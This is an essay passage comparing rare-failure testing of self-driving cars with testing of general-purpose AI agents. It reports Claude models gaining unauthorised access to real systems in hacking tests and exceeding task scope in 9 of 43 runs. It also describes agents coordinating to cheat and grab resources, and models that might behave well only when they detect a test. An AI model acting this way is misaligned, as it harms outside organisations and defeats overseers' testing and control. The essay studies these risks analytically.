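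Suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests produces a harmful reply once in 10 million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 100,000. Asking each request once would almost certainly reveal nothing. Yet the line gives these forecasts:

| Number of requests | Chance of a harmful reply to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,700 |
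| 100,000 | about 1 in 360 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 66 |

Jones and colleagues' method can reveal a risk of failure even when a test produces no failures, because it takes into account how close the model came to failing. The 3/*n* rule uses only the fact that no failures occurred.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" checked its forecasts against larger samples and found that they could predict when several kinds of bad behaviour would emerge, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as were tested. That range is useful, but a developer who tests 1,000 requests and then serves a billion has to extrapolate a million-fold.

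Extending the line also magnifies small errors. In the example above, if the riskiest of 1,000 requests really produced a harmful reply once in 30,000 tries, the forecast for a million requests would be about 1 in 15 instead of 1 in 66. Fitting the line to many requests reduces this problem.

A bigger limitation is distribution shift. If users discover a new way to get around a model's safeguards, their requests will come from a population the researchers never sampled, so the line doesn't apply to those requests.

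## Which lessons carry over from cars to general-purpose AI

Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that self-driving cars and chatbots both use statistics to guess what should come next, whether a word or a turn of the steering wheel, without understanding their situation. She expected language models to struggle, as the cars do, when conditions differ from their training data.

Repeated tests partly support her, since a model that solves three versions of an easy puzzle can still fail the fourth. But the same precautions may not work for both cars and general-purpose AI, because driving has several features that make rare failures easier to count and contain, and general-purpose AI lacks many of them.

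| Feature of driving | Lesson from cars | For general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded operational design domain | Keep the system where engineers have tested it | Weaker, except for narrow products |
| Natural unit of exposure | Divide failures by miles | Weaker, because no single unit replaces the mile |
| Human benchmark | Compare the machine with the people it replaces | Weaker, because few jobs have good records of human error |
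| Safe stop | A confused system should usually stop | Stronger for answers and drafts, weaker for actions that nobody can undo |
| Human supervisor | People stop watching a machine that usually works | Stronger |
| Many copies of the same software | One flaw can affect a whole fleet | Stronger |
| Few hostile users | Ordinary conditions matter more than attacks | Absent, because people attack AI models constantly |
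| Limited harm from one failure | Frequent small harms can outweigh rare large ones | Absent for the most capable systems |
| Crash reports and recalls | Outsiders can find and correct repeated faults | Weaker so far, though some faults are easier to correct |

### Limits on what an agent can do

Engineers use a car's operational design domain to decide which conditions to test, as Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. A general-purpose model has no comparable description, because its users decide what to do with it.

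Developers can still limit what an agent can access, for example by running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. These limits can fail much as Tesla's did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Nothing enforced the limit in the instructions, just as nothing enforced the rule in Tesla's manual about which highways suited automatic steering.

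Enforced limits make an agent safer but less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. An airline can accept such limits for an agent that only changes bookings, but someone who wants an agent to handle whatever comes up will probably keep widening its access.

### Counting failures and comparing them with people

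The four incidents also show how hard it is to choose a unit of exposure. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) from hacking tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in all, or one per 120 million.

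The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work, not because the models had become safer. A car has some chance of crashing on almost every mile, but in many transcripts a model has no chance to break into anything. A useful rate would include only the occasions when a particular harm was possible, so researchers would need a different count for each kind of harm.

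General-purpose AI also often lacks a human benchmark. Police recorded human drivers' crashes before driverless cars arrived, but nobody keeps national records of how often programmers delete the wrong file. Researchers can collect their own data on human performance, and one such test compared human and automated supervisors of a programming agent.

### How carefully people review agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

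A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. According to the software company Hyrax, people reviewing 1,053 such commands stopped only 143 of them, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The reviewers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic calls this decline approval fatigue, and it resembles the automation complacency in Tempe. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because the reviewers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. A driver can see a truck ahead, whereas a line of code may give little sign of what it will do. Users reject 39% of the agent's longer plans, so they may supervise better when they have fewer, clearer decisions to make, though they could also be rejecting plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

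Anthropic responded by letting the classifier approve most commands. This should reduce harm if people use the agent as before. The share of dangerous commands that get through falls from 86% to 11%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through as before. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer this approach, since business users who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes.

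Adding a human check to the classifier would help only a little. If the person's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, the person would catch 13.6% of the commands the classifier missed, reducing the share that gets through from 11% to 9.5%. Claude Code does return to asking the user after repeated blocks, but by then the user has been warned that something may be wrong and might be more careful than the people in the test.

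### Stopping safely

An uncertain chatbot can reply "I don't know," which is much easier than finding a safe place to stop a car on a freeway. A programming agent can often pause before it makes a change, and the user can restore an earlier version if the change was a mistake.

Stopping is less useful once an agent has sent an email, transferred money or deleted the only copy of a file. It can also leave a job half done, such as moving customer records between databases. As with Waymo's school-bus failures, a safe stop works only if the software recognises that something is wrong.

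### Shared faults and hostile users

Many cars can repeat a mistake because they run the same software. One AI model may serve far more users than any fleet has cars, and those users also share its safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's safety claims, notes that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers. No single user's bad experience would have revealed that gap. After finding it, the company raised its estimate of the risk that people would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons.

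Agents can also influence each other, which driverless cars seldom do. In the essay *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe groups of OpenAI agents that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and obtain resources and internet access. The three writers believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they have an interest in telling the story dramatically. Still, if agents can pass a bad plan to one another, they are much more likely to all fail together than if each failed independently.

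Hostile users make average failure rates less informative. If one request in ten million leads a model to give dangerous help, an ordinary user will almost certainly never make that request, but an attacker can search for it, repeat it and share it. Few people gain anything by putting stickers on stop signs to fool cars, whereas a successful attack on an AI model could be valuable to a criminal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

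### Will unreliability slow adoption?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to be slow to trust AI with dangerous work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. According to Prospect magazine, two of their reasons are that hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed in use, and that edge cases made self-driving cars take far longer than their developers expected. They think AI will need decades to transform most fields.

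In his slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan adds that slow adoption slows improvement, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. In his early figures, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The usual reply is that software spreads much faster than cars. Waymo had about 4,500 driverless cars 17 years after Google's project began, and needed permission to run them. Anthropic gave its agents more freedom by changing a default setting. It kept the new setting optional for its largest business customers and for developers who build on its models. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations are more careful when the stakes are higher. But a programmer can use an agent on software for a hospital or a bank without anyone first deciding that the work is safety-critical. Narayanan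 and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for medical devices, which regulators must approve, than for general-purpose agents.

According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their work, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control, with supervising AI making up more and more of their work. The Claude Code test suggests that people may keep the job of supervisor without being very good at it.

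### Are catastrophes in the same tail as small mistakes?

A car crash can harm only people near the car, but an AI agent with access to important computer systems could do far more damage. Cummings wrote in 2023 that a language model might produce nonsense but a self-driving car could kill. That contrast was reasonable for a chatbot, but it does not fit such an agent.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether the worst AI failures belong to the same long tail as everyday ones. Those who think they do sometimes use the example of a fire insurer whose smallest fire costs $1 million and whose largest costs $10 billion. One fire in ten costs more than $10 million, one in 100 more than $100 million, and so on. If the insurer learns to prevent every fire below $100 million, it eliminates 99% of fires but only about half of its expected losses. The other half comes from fires it has rarely or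 never seen, so it has had little chance to learn from them.

If the losses had no upper limit, the expected loss would be infinite both before and after the improvement. Critics of the example reply that real losses always have a limit, and that most long tails consist of many unrelated problems that each cause modest harm. Fixing problems as they appear can then make a product good enough, even if some never get fixed.

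The critics also argue that an existential catastrophe is a different kind of event, because software is unlikely to cause one by accident. The system would have to be trying to cause it. It would also have to handle situations that nobody had faced before, since there would be no earlier catastrophe to learn from. A system that could do this would probably make few of the silly mistakes that driverless cars make.

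The strongest argument against using small mistakes to forecast misalignment is that a system's abilities could carry over to new situations while its aims do not. Even a machine that predicted human wishes perfectly would not necessarily act on them. If a system gets better at everything it attempts, its crash rate or test score will improve whether or not it has the aims its developers intended.

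A machine can cause a disaster short of extinction without being hostile or brilliant. In 2012 someone at the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real stock market. The firm corrected the mistake in about 45 minutes, which was too late to save the company. Hacking tests of Claude went wrong in a similar way when a supposed simulation was connected to real systems. The size of such an accident can depend more on what an agent has access to than on how intelligent it is.

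### Brittleness or misalignment?

Investigators can struggle to tell a simple mistake from the pursuit of a wrong aim. According to a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic told Congress that a configuration mistake explained some of its hacking incidents better than misaligned goals did. It later withdrew that description.

Another case is harder to blame on configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so this rate doesn't indicate how often the same thing would happen in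 ordinary use. But the incident shows that a capable model can do harm while working on the task it was given.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They divided a model's errors over repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They treat bias as a sign of consistently pursuing the wrong objective, and variance as a sign of the disorder that causes industrial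 accidents.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The extra thought that hard questions need does not fully explain this, because when the researchers split the attempts at each question by length, the longer half had similar accuracy but more incoherent errors.

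Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were at least as incoherent as smaller models', though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

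Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results are good evidence that a capable model's mistakes can be erratic, but much weaker evidence against misalignment.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more dependable. If bias falls from 10 to 1 and variance falls from 10 to 3, variance's share rises from 50% to 75%, even though variance has fallen by 70%.

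The measure also treats almost any rare failure as incoherent. If a model does something forbidden in a proportion *p* of runs, and the right proportion is zero, the squared error is *p* and the squared bias is *p*². Variance therefore makes up 1 − *p* of the error. By this calculation, Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions were 79% incoherent, no matter how purposefully it acted in those nine runs. A model that carried out a careful act of sabotage once in 1,000 runs would count as 99.9% incoherent.

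Finally, the tests mostly had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues say their tasks had no serious mismatch between what the developers rewarded and what they wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, bias will come to dominate as models improve, and they recommend more research on it. So their results don't rule out the failures that alignment researchers fear most.

Averaging several answers reduces variance. With one OpenAI model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. That works for an exam question, but an agent usually can't take an action in the world 32 times and average the results.

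### Safety cases and incident reports for AI

AI companies have started to write documents that resemble the safety cases in UL 4600. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) describes the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, or models that recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

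That second possibility undermines a basic assumption of road testing. The 3/*n* rule works only if a system is as likely to fail in the test as in use. Nobody expects a car to drive better because it recognises a test route, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of tests and still fail in use.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing safety cases, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. Waymo's claims are easy to check by comparison, since a car either entered a closed lane or didn't. AI companies could make some similarly checkable claims, such as that their agents exceed their permissions no more than a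 certain number of times, but those claims wouldn't cover the whole danger.

Outsiders also need to see the evidence. METR reviewed private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions, but most of the key evidence behind them was redacted by Anthropic, which said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash, by contrast, let other engineers check Uber's mistakes second by second.

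Incident reporting is also harder for AI. A crash usually leaves damage and witnesses, while an agent's break-in may leave only a few lines in a log. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents missed a group of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident only while preparing records for METR. Painter (2026) said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain critical incidents, but no public record shows both how often AI systems fail and how much they are used, as Waymo's data do for crashes and miles driven.

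Correcting a fault in an AI model can be easier than recalling a car. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. It can't do this if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can keep a copy.

Staged release also carries over only in part. A car company can start with a few cars and expand as evidence builds up. An AI company can start with a few customers, but its own staff may already be using the model on important systems. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report*, a catastrophe from misalignment is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. Limiting public access therefore does little to reduce what the company sees as the larger risk. Anthropic has also dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its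 models were safe enough. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

### How long low capability is reassuring

In October, METR examined Anthropic's August argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also unsure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

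This argument resembles Brooks's reassurance that a machine that can't drive isn't about to take over the world. It can be correct for the models under review, but it weakens as models improve. A good safeguard might still work on next year's model, though an inability won't last once developers succeed in making models more capable.

The reassurance was already weakening in 2026. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second *Risk Reports* of the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold for automating research. If the length of task that leading models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it grew by a factor of about 2.5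 between mid-July and early December.

A model that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous, and weaknesses remain. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions. METR judged that the model probably couldn't reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. But the model did too well for the tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR therefore relied partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic, and said it would need to develop harder tasks to set a limit by testing alone.
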